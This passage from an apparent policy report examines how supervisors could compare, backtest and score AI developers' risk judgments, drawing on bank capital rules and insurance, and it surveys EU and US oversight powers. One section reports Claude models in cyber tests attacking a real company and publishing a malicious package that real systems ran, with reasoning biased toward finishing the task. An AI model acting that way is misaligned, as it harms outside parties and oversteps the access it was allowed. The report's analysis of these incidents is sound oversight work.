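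Developers can also share a pessimistic error. Many tests use written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be of little use to a novice who can't handle laboratory equipment. All the developers might also assume an unrealistically skilled and patient attacker, or round up whenever they are unsure. A company may even benefit from calling its model dangerous, because this makes the model sound powerful. A dramatic incident could also raise every estimate at once. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, insurers raised the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport more than 275-fold, though this was partly because their reserves were depleted. Comparing developers with each other can't reveal shared pessimism any more than shared optimism, and the resulting harms include blocked medical research and delays to useful products.

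### When a competitor's safeguards become the standard

Some safety frameworks allow one company's lenient judgment to affect the others directly. GovAI found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under the version of its framework then in force, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the American government for regulation. Anthropic has since revised its framework.

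OpenAI's clause had stricter conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company had to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

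A developer that uses one of these clauses has to judge that the competitor's model has crossed the threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. It could easily get any of these judgments wrong, because competitors keep some safeguards secret and developers struggle to measure even their own models. GovAI points out that relaxing safeguards adds little risk only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, because a second poorly protected model exposes more people.

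Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models, all above the threshold. A mistakenly judges its model to be below the threshold and releases it with weak safeguards. B judges its own model correctly, but tests A's model, sees that a dangerous model is already available and relaxes its own safeguards. C does the same. Only A misjudged its model's capability, but all three models now have weak safeguards. If the supervisor asks how much risk each release adds, all three developers will report a low number, A by mistake and B and C because A's model is already out.

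Meta's 2025 framework had a similar problem. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario required that particular model. Under a literal reading, if two equally capable models each made the scenario possible, neither would be critical, because an attacker could use the other one.

Small increases in risk can also add up without any developer making a mistake. If five developers each add one percentage point, each can accurately call its own contribution small while the total reaches about five points. A supervisor should therefore ask every developer to measure risk against the same fixed baseline, such as a world with only the models of 2023, as well as against competitors' current models.

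A supervisor could still use these clauses to find A's mistake. Before B can relax its safeguards on these grounds, it must conclude that A's model has crossed a threshold, which contradicts A's verdict. If B had to send the supervisor its evidence before changing anything, the supervisor could investigate A's model while B's safeguards were still in place.

### Estimates from outside the industry

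An outside estimate reveals a shared error only if the outsider doesn't make the same one. In the opening example, an assessor who used the developers' tests might estimate 2% when the developers estimated 1%. The supervisor would see a gap of one point when the true gap was four. Even a financially independent assessor can make the same error as developers, as METR's team did when it did not expect the acceleration it later found at Anthropic.

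The German study offers some evidence that outside estimates restrain banks from underreporting risk. Behn and colleagues found less underreporting for companies that had an external credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's PD with the rating. But only 0.1% of the companies in their sample had one. In 2013, after the study period, the European Central Bank reviewed 25 German banks, which then had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans. The mortgage crisis shows how such a check can fail. Standard & Poor's was independent of the banks that bought mortgage securities, but its database of loans started in 1998, so its data had the same gap as everyone else's.

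Insurers are a promising alternative because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurance premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest US government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

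Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics, while business-interruption insurers lost heavily from lockdowns they had not foreseen. AI insurers would also have to learn about the technology from the companies they insure, since most experts work there. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to an insurer they owned jointly. The engineers would improve the insurer's knowledge but might bring the industry's assumptions with them.

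Forecasters and domain experts have different weaknesses. A forecaster with a good record on short-term questions may know little about AI and rely on the developers' own system cards. A virologist knows where novices fail in the laboratory but may not know how much help a model can give. The supervisor could give both groups the raw test transcripts and ask for estimates before they read the developers' conclusions.

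A supervisor could also pay a team to make an adversarial estimate, the highest estimate of risk it can defend. Before the mortgage crisis, the bank's analysts gave the meltdown a probability but did not discuss its consequences, which an adversarial team would have had to explain. Because the team is supposed to estimate high, the supervisor should not average its number with the others. The supervisor should look at what the team can demonstrate, such as a working attack or a group of novices who complete a harmless version of the task.

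Regulators can also limit the damage from a shared error without finding it. The final Basel III rules raise the minimum PD and set an output floor, which limits how far a bank's internal models can reduce its required capital below the standard approach's level. In the safest quarter of the German internal-model loans, reported PDs implied about €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, while actual defaults implied €6.10. The standard approach would have required €8. If a bank held only these loans, an illustrative floor of 70% would have raised its required capital to €5.60 per €100, even if every other bank had made the same error.

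A floor might also encourage more honest estimates. When the floor determines how much capital a bank must hold, the bank gains nothing by lowering its PDs further, much as German banks gained nothing from low PDs under the standard approach. An AI regulator could require certain safeguards for any model above a set test score, whatever the developer concluded about its risk. The developer would have less reason to understate the risk, but more reason to make the model score low on the test. Behn and colleagues raise a related concern that banks would also adapt to risk models built by supervisors.

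The table shows how each outside check could repeat the developers' error, and what would reveal it.

| Outside check | How it could repeat the error | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | Uses the developers' tests or sees only results they selected | Higher scores on new tasks with different tools |
| Forecasters | Rely on system cards and on years without a catastrophe | Large changes in their estimates after they read raw transcripts |
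| Domain experts | Accept the developers' account of what a model can do | A trial in which novices do much better than the experts predicted |
| Insurers | Leave an unrecognised danger out of the price | Near misses of a kind that their policies don't mention |
| Regulator's minimum | Copies the industry's view of what is safe | Dangerous results from models that fall below the trigger |
| Adversarial team | Tries only attacks that developers already know | Successful attacks by other people after the team has finished |

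The developers' written reasons can help supervisors decide which check to pay for first. Supervisors normally read them to find out why one company differs from the rest, but they could also list the assumptions that appear in every submission. In 2005, that list would have included the belief that house prices would not fall across the whole country. If all five AI developers assume that novices can't learn a certain laboratory technique from a model, supervisors could test that assumption in a single trial, even though no developer disputes it.

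## Whether past risk judgments can be scored against later evidence

Later events can expose a mistake that a whole industry made, as borrowers' defaults did for the German banks. Bank supervisors check earlier risk estimates against what later happened, a method called backtesting. It works best for trading, where a bank estimates its possible loss every day and learns the result a day later. AI developers make far fewer judgments, and the outcomes they worry about most have not occurred, so a supervisor would have to find other claims to check.

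### A year of daily losses

The method dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank calculates its value at risk (VaR) over one day instead of ten. A day with a loss above this figure is an exception. An accurate model should produce exceptions on only 1% of days, or an average of 2.5 over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

The supervisor counts the exceptions and places the bank in the green zone for zero to four, the yellow zone (amber in the current rules) for five to nine, or the red zone for ten or more. Outside the green zone, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier that turns the model's output into a capital requirement, by up to a third in the red zone.

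The current version of the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities that these boundaries are based on. The second column of the table assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution.

| Share of days the model really covers | How far it understates VaR | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
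| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck, while a bank that understates its risk by 12% stays there 44% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off could keep both errors rare, so it placed the burden of proof on banks in the middle zone. A bank there has to show that its model is sound, and it should have an explanation on file for every exception, such as a wrongly recorded position, an imprecise model or bad luck. In the red zone, the higher requirement is almost automatic, though the Committee allowed for the rare case in which a single sudden market shift causes many exceptions.

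The Committee also had to decide which losses to count. A bank estimates the risk of the positions it holds at the end of the day, but its traders change those positions the next morning. Income from their trades or from fees can then hide a bad estimate, so banks must also calculate what they would have gained or lost if nobody had traded. Under the current rules, the supervisor uses whichever result gives more exceptions.

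### Banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for self-serving optimism by using exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceed its reported value at risk (VaR). They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on only 1% of days. Too many exceptions therefore suggest that the bank's VaR estimate was too low.

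When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself and controlled for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor general market turmoil explains the result.

Some banks might still have been unprepared for the 2008 crisis, and lost capital at the same time as their models failed. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A fifth exception moves a bank into the yellow zone, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, and that reason weakens once the bank has crossed the boundary. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just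 below it. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of banks' models would not change so sharply at that point. But trouble in a bank's particular holdings could also last into the next quarter, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

The study shows two weaknesses that a similar scoring system for AI developers would share. A bank that understates its risk saves capital at once and pays later, if at all. An AI developer would get its release immediately and its score perhaps a year later, when newer models had replaced the one it misjudged. A clean record can also be misleading. From 2002 to 2006, the banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter, when accurate models would have produced about 0.63. A supervisor who looked at the record in 2006 would have thought the banks too cautious, but they averaged 1.52 exceptions per quarter from 2007 to 2009.

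### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

A supervisor can't backtest predictions of catastrophe in this way. Suppose a developer has released 20 frontier models and none has caused one. If every release carried the same probability p, the chance of 20 clean releases would be (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 13.9%

The clean record therefore rules out only risks above about one in seven per release. The developer would need 299 clean releases to bring that bound below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. These bounds also assume that the risk stays constant, but each new model can usually do more than the last.

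The record also provides almost no evidence about which of two developers is right. If one puts the risk at 1% per release and the other at 0.01%, a hundredfold difference, the chance of 20 clean releases is 82% under the first estimate and 99.8% under the second.

### Claims that can fail within months

Risk judgments rest on smaller claims that events can contradict much sooner. The table shows four kinds, with invented examples.

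| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of capability | A 20% chance that the next model completes at least half of 40 named tasks | The same tasks, run under the same conditions |
| Threshold not crossed | A 10% chance that a second team finds within six months that this model had crossed it | A new assessment of the same version with better elicitation |
| Safeguards resist attack | A 10% chance that testers find a general jailbreak in 500 hours | A paid attack of that length |
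| Expected incident rate | Two confirmed cases of serious misuse in the next year | A count with a fixed definition and a fixed search effort |

A supervisor can check a developer's predicted incident rate much as it checks how often a bank's trading losses exceed the bank's own risk estimate. If incidents occur independently and the developer is right to expect two a year, the chance of seven or more in a year is only about 0.5%.

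For claims that either hold or fail, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability and the result:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the probability that the developer gave to failure, and o is 1 if the claim failed and 0 if it held. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer makes 20 claims, gives each a 10% chance of failing, and six fail. Each failure adds 0.81 and each success adds 0.01, for an average of 0.25. The developer would have got the same score by saying 50% every time. If it had said 30%, each failure would have added 0.49 and each success 0.09, for an average of 0.21.

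Exaggerating the danger also worsens the score. If only two of the 20 claims had failed, the developer would have scored 0.09 by estimating a 10% chance of failure for each and 0.13 by estimating 30%. A developer gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, which matters if developers might otherwise call everything risky to protect themselves.

A developer also scores better if it can tell which claims are weak. Suppose again that six of the twenty claims fail, but the developer had given ten claims a 50% chance of failing and the other ten a 10% chance. If five of the first group and one of the second fail, the developer scores 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 it would get for giving every claim a 30% chance.

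A supervisor can learn about as much from 20 of a developer's claims as from 250 days of a bank's results, because the claims fail more often. The Basel Committee's rule for drawing the zones, applied to 20 claims with a 10% failure rate, gives a green zone of zero to three failures, an amber zone of four to seven and a red zone of eight or more. The developer with six failures would be in amber. A developer whose 10% is accurate would fall outside the green zone 13% of the time, and one whose true failure rate is 30% would stay in it 11% of the time. Over 250 days, a bank with an accurate model would fall outside the green zone 11% of the time, and one whose model covers 97% of days instead of the claimed 99% would stay in it 13% of the time.

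This calculation assumes that the claims fail independently. If a developer bases all 20 on one test suite with a faulty grader, they may fail together, and the supervisor would then have observed only one mistake.

Even the Brier score is of little use for very unlikely events. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a developer says 0.01%, its expected score is only 0.0001 worse than if it had said 1%. A logarithmic score penalizes this error more heavily. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the developer gave to what happened, so if the event occurred, it would be 4.6 for a developer that had said 1% and 9.2 for one that had said 0.01%. But the supervisor would have to wait for the event to see this difference.

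### Novices in a laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 provides a rare check on predictions about biological risk. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

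Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had predicted 27% with AI, or about 21 people, and 12% without. Hong and colleagues were even further off when they planned the size of the trial, assuming 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

The result suggests that some companies had been too cautious. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a weapon. Two of those models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, were available in the trial, though GPT-5 only for the last few weeks.

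But the trial didn't rule it out either, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practised users may do better. The forecasts were clearly too high. The companies' precautions look stronger than necessary for novices in 2025, but a company can take precautions against something without predicting that it will happen.

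### An explanation that lasted six weeks

The incidents in Irregular's cybersecurity tests are an example in the other direction. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what three Claude models did after a misconfiguration let them reach the internet. Each had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

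Anthropic judged in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' written reasoning often described their surroundings as simulated, as their instructions did. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had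 acted recklessly.

The encouraging sign did not hold up either. When the researchers reran the internal model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. The July judgment was therefore based on a lucky result, not on the model's usual behavior. A supervisor could make the same mistake by scoring a developer on one dramatic success or failure.

A bad connection could not explain all the evidence. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

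Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, and there was no forecast for such a case to score. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models were correct when they concluded that the setting was fake. But Anthropic could now predict the rate for its next model and compare the prediction with the result.

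### A short ledger

The table includes these judgments and two about the speed of AI research. It compares the first, Anthropic's August judgment that METR questioned, with the company's later S-1 statement, which Cotra reports. The second comes from outside the companies, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They write that the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027.

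| Judgment | Later evidence | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: three companies could not rule out that new models would help make biological weapons (Transformer) | No significant gain for novices in the core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Probably too cautious for novices at the time, but not refuted |
| Forecast for the 2025 trial: 27% succeed with AI, 12% without | 5.2% and 6.6% (Hong and colleagues) | Too high, especially with AI |
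| July 2026: the cyber incidents were mainly operational failures (Anthropic) | Reruns showed biased reasoning and recklessness (Anthropic) | Too lenient |
| July 2026: safeguards on released models would have blocked the behaviour (Anthropic) | Cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and a separate check on agents' actions two of them (Anthropic) | Largely right |
| August 2026: AI had not doubled the pace of research (Anthropic) | "May imminently meet" the threshold by November (Cotra) | Unresolved |
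| Earlier in 2026: 50% chance before 2029 that AI researchers surpass the best human team (Lifland and colleagues) | The same forecasters now expect it in 2027 | Not yet scorable, since a new forecast is not an outcome |

Past risk judgments have been wrong in both directions. People overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and Anthropic was too quick to excuse its models' behaviour. A supervisor who raised every risk estimate to correct for optimism would have made the biology forecasts worse.

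The ledger is too short and too selective to rank developers. Anthropic appears most often partly because it searched its own records and published what it found, and a company that had never looked would have fewer errors listed. To avoid punishing candour, a supervisor would have to score claims that every developer registers in advance, and have someone other than the developer check at least some of the results.

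### Why the marking is difficult

Most of the entries would be hard to turn into a Brier score because they include no probability and no test. "Closer to" an operational failure could cover almost any mixture of causes. "Meaningful help" is also vague. If one developer had said in 2025 that its model gave novices meaningful help and another had said its model didn't, both could cite the estimate of 1.4 and its wide interval. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help counts as meaningful.

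A measure can also change between the forecast and the result. METR's "time horizon" rates models by how long people take to do the hardest tasks the models can manage. When METR (2026) updated its pool of tasks in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A forecast of rapid progress might therefore look accurate on coding tasks but overstate progress on tasks that require judgment. The problem is likely to get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming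 harder to measure.

A supervisor should settle each claim with the original test and threshold wording, even if the developer has since adopted better ones. For example, if a developer forecast that no new model would get full marks on the old test and they all do, that test still shows the forecast was wrong. The developer can make another forecast for the new measure, but shouldn't be able to replace the original forecast.

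Safeguards also make risk judgments harder to score. Suppose a developer says that its model could help novices cause serious harm, adds strong protections, and no harm follows. The warning may have been wrong, or the protections may have worked. Banks face the same problem when traders change positions after the bank has estimated its risk, and the Basel Committee's solution would transfer well. The developer should make one prediction about the model without safeguards, which a controlled trial can check, and another about the product that people use. Hong and colleagues' trial was informative about the models' ability because the classifiers were off.

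One event can also count against one prediction and in favour of another. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had thwarted a large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. If Anthropic had predicted that nobody could use Claude for such an attack, it would have been wrong, but the case would support a prediction that it would catch anyone who tried. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These case studies cover only misuse that Anthropic found, so they can't show how much it missed, and a longer list next year might only mean that it had searched harder.

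If a developer can choose the denominator of an incident rate after predicting the rate, it can make almost any prediction come true. The cyber incidents show how much the denominator matters. In July, Anthropic had found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. It then found a seventh, which its first search had missed, and widened the review to 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The rate became about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower, although the models' behaviour had not improved by that much.

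Hindsight also makes the scoring unfair, because warning signs are easier to see once the outcome is known. Anthropic, which had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly, says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. But its July post already mentioned that Mythos 5 had at first recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. A supervisor could judge whether the July conclusion was careless or merely unlucky by giving the July evidence to reviewers who don't know what happened next and asking how likely they think the conclusion is to be right. If most of them agreed with Anthropic, the error would be due mainly to the evidence.

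### What to write down before a release

A developer could avoid many of these arguments with a few pages of notes for each release. For every claim, it should record a statement that an outsider could find true or false, a probability, a deadline and the name of whoever will decide. It should also identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, and the tools and hours that testers may use. For example:

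> There is a 10% probability that, by 1 June, a named outside team with 500 hours and its own tools will find a prompt that gets this version, with its classifiers on, to answer at least eight of ten listed questions.

For incident rates, the developer should define an incident, state the denominator and commit to a constant search effort, such as reviewing the same number of randomly chosen conversations every month. If its staff disagree about a probability, it should record the range of their estimates. It should also keep the evidence its staff had at the time for blind reviewers to use later.

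The developer should give an outside assessor a dated copy of its forecasts before the release, and add later forecasts without deleting earlier ones. Five claims for each of four releases would give a supervisor 20 claims a year. The supervisor should set some of the questions for every developer, because a company that chose only easy claims would score well without skill. Common questions could also reveal an error that all the developers share. If all five developers gave the same 20 claims a 10% chance of failing and six failed, their forecasts would have been identical, but each developer would get a Brier score of 0.25.

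Most deadlines for scoring risk judgments should fall within a few months. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied could gain from a low risk estimate long before they were penalised for it. A developer has less opportunity to gain this way if it learns its score before its next release.

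## Who could require comparable submissions from every developer

A developer that expects to look lenient has little reason to join a comparison voluntarily. Article 78 of the EU's banking directive requires banks with internal models to take part in comparisons. To do the same with AI, an authority would have to make every developer answer the same question about the same reference case, in the same format. As of December 2026, several authorities can make developers report on their own models, but none clearly has the power to make them all assess the same model.

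### The European AI Office

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three articles of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set out the steps:

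- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying with the Act.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's information was insufficient, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm in the EU.
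- Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at other organisations after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The Office can therefore question many developers at once and press those whose answers fall short.

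It is less clear that the Office could ask about a reference case. A developer could object that its opinion of someone else's model is irrelevant to its own compliance. The Office could reply that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and that a reference case would show whether they can. That argument is plausible but untested. Legal experts already dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins, so a developer might well contest this more unusual request.

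The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gets closer to a common format. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the EU market. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found nothing like these conditions in the system cards they studied. Although the reports share headings, each company assesses its own model against risk levels it sets itself, so the companies' judgments aren't directly comparable.

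The Code also lets a company do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone on sale before the Code appeared, or have been through the company's full risk assessment. The new model must not introduce new ways of causing harm, score more than negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, or differ in any other way likely to add risk. If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators.

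This exemption saves work on minor updates, and the limit on benchmark scores stops a company from using it for a much more capable model. However, the company decides for itself whether the model qualifies. If it underestimated the risk of the first model, it can repeat the mistake with the second without an outsider testing either model. The AI Office could check how companies use the exemption by giving them all the same file on two unnamed models and asking whether the second is similarly safe. A company that said yes when the others said no would have to explain its reasoning.

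### State laws on self-assessment

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the bargain as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims.

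New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it has some experience judging their risk models.

Both laws require developers to report their own assessments, but not to take part in a common exercise. A developer complies with California's SB 53 by applying its own thresholds to its own model and publishing the result. Five developers could all do this accurately, and nobody could compare their reports, for the same reasons that readers can't compare system cards.

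A common exercise could still make these laws easier to enforce. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An optimistic developer will usually claim this exception, and a court would struggle to decide what estimate was reasonable. If four other developers had read the same evidence and estimated five times as much risk, the state would at least have a benchmark for reasonableness.

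### Washington and the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement, which the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of each model, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

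The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement doesn't mention a shared reference case, and each company could satisfy it with a different auditor using different methods. The regular meetings are the most useful part for a comparison, because the companies could use them to agree on a reference case.

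The June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity is also voluntary. One clause, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), rules out reading that part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance of models. The clause would not forbid an exercise common to all developers, but the order gives nobody the power to require one. The administration does have other forceful tools. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models that same month, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Export controls can stop a model from being sold, but they are a poor way to find out how a company judges risk.

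A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go much further. It would let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set the format of developers' reports and minimum requirements for their safety frameworks. Large developers would submit summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor, who would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings".

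These powers would give the government answers in the same format and a way to check them, but the bill doesn't include a common exercise. It could even make answers harder to compare, because it would license competing assessors instead of fixing one testing method. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises this approach, and competition may well improve the methods. But if Anthropic's assessor is strict and OpenAI's is lenient, the difference between their reports will partly reflect the choice of assessor. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring every assessor to rate the same reference case before receiving a licence, which the bill's broad rule-making powers might already allow.

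The bill's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a standards body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA has power over brokers because American law requires most of them to join. Without a similar law, an AI developer could leave the new body if it disliked a finding.

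Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed something closer to a benchmarking exercise, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies would test one another's models before release. Comparing the results with each company's estimate for its own model would show whether ownership affected the estimates. Nobody has yet agreed to do this.

### Government testing institutes

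The American and British governments already have agencies that could run a common exercise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as earlier agreements with other companies, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement.

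Both institutes depend on companies' consent. A draft bill described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) would establish CAISI in law and have its director oversee evaluations of American and foreign competitors' systems. That would make CAISI more permanent, but permission to evaluate models would not let it require a company to submit its own risk judgment. The institutes would be better suited to preparing the reference cases and reading the answers for an authority with legal powers.

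The table compares the options.

| Authority or arrangement | Power to compel | Companies covered | Staff able to interpret answers | Power to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information about compliance; untested for a reference case | Any that offer a covered model in the EU, including Chinese companies | Its own specialists, a scientific panel and outside experts | Tests, fines, restrictions and recall |
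| California, SB 53 | Developers' own assessments only | Large frontier developers | An emergency agency that is new to the subject | Fines |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers' own assessments only | Large frontier developers | A new office inside a financial supervisor | Fines |
| White House Joint Commitment | None | Six American companies | Each company's own auditor | None |
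| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Own assessments in a set format, plus assessors' reports | Mainly a few large American companies | Commerce Department and licensed assessors | Repeat assessments, fines and emergency orders |
| Industry standards body (under discussion) | Only what members accept | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the talks | Could borrow companies' specialists | Undecided |
| CAISI | None | Companies with agreements | Specialist testers | None of its own |
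| UK AI Security Institute | None | Companies that give access | Specialist testers | None of its own |

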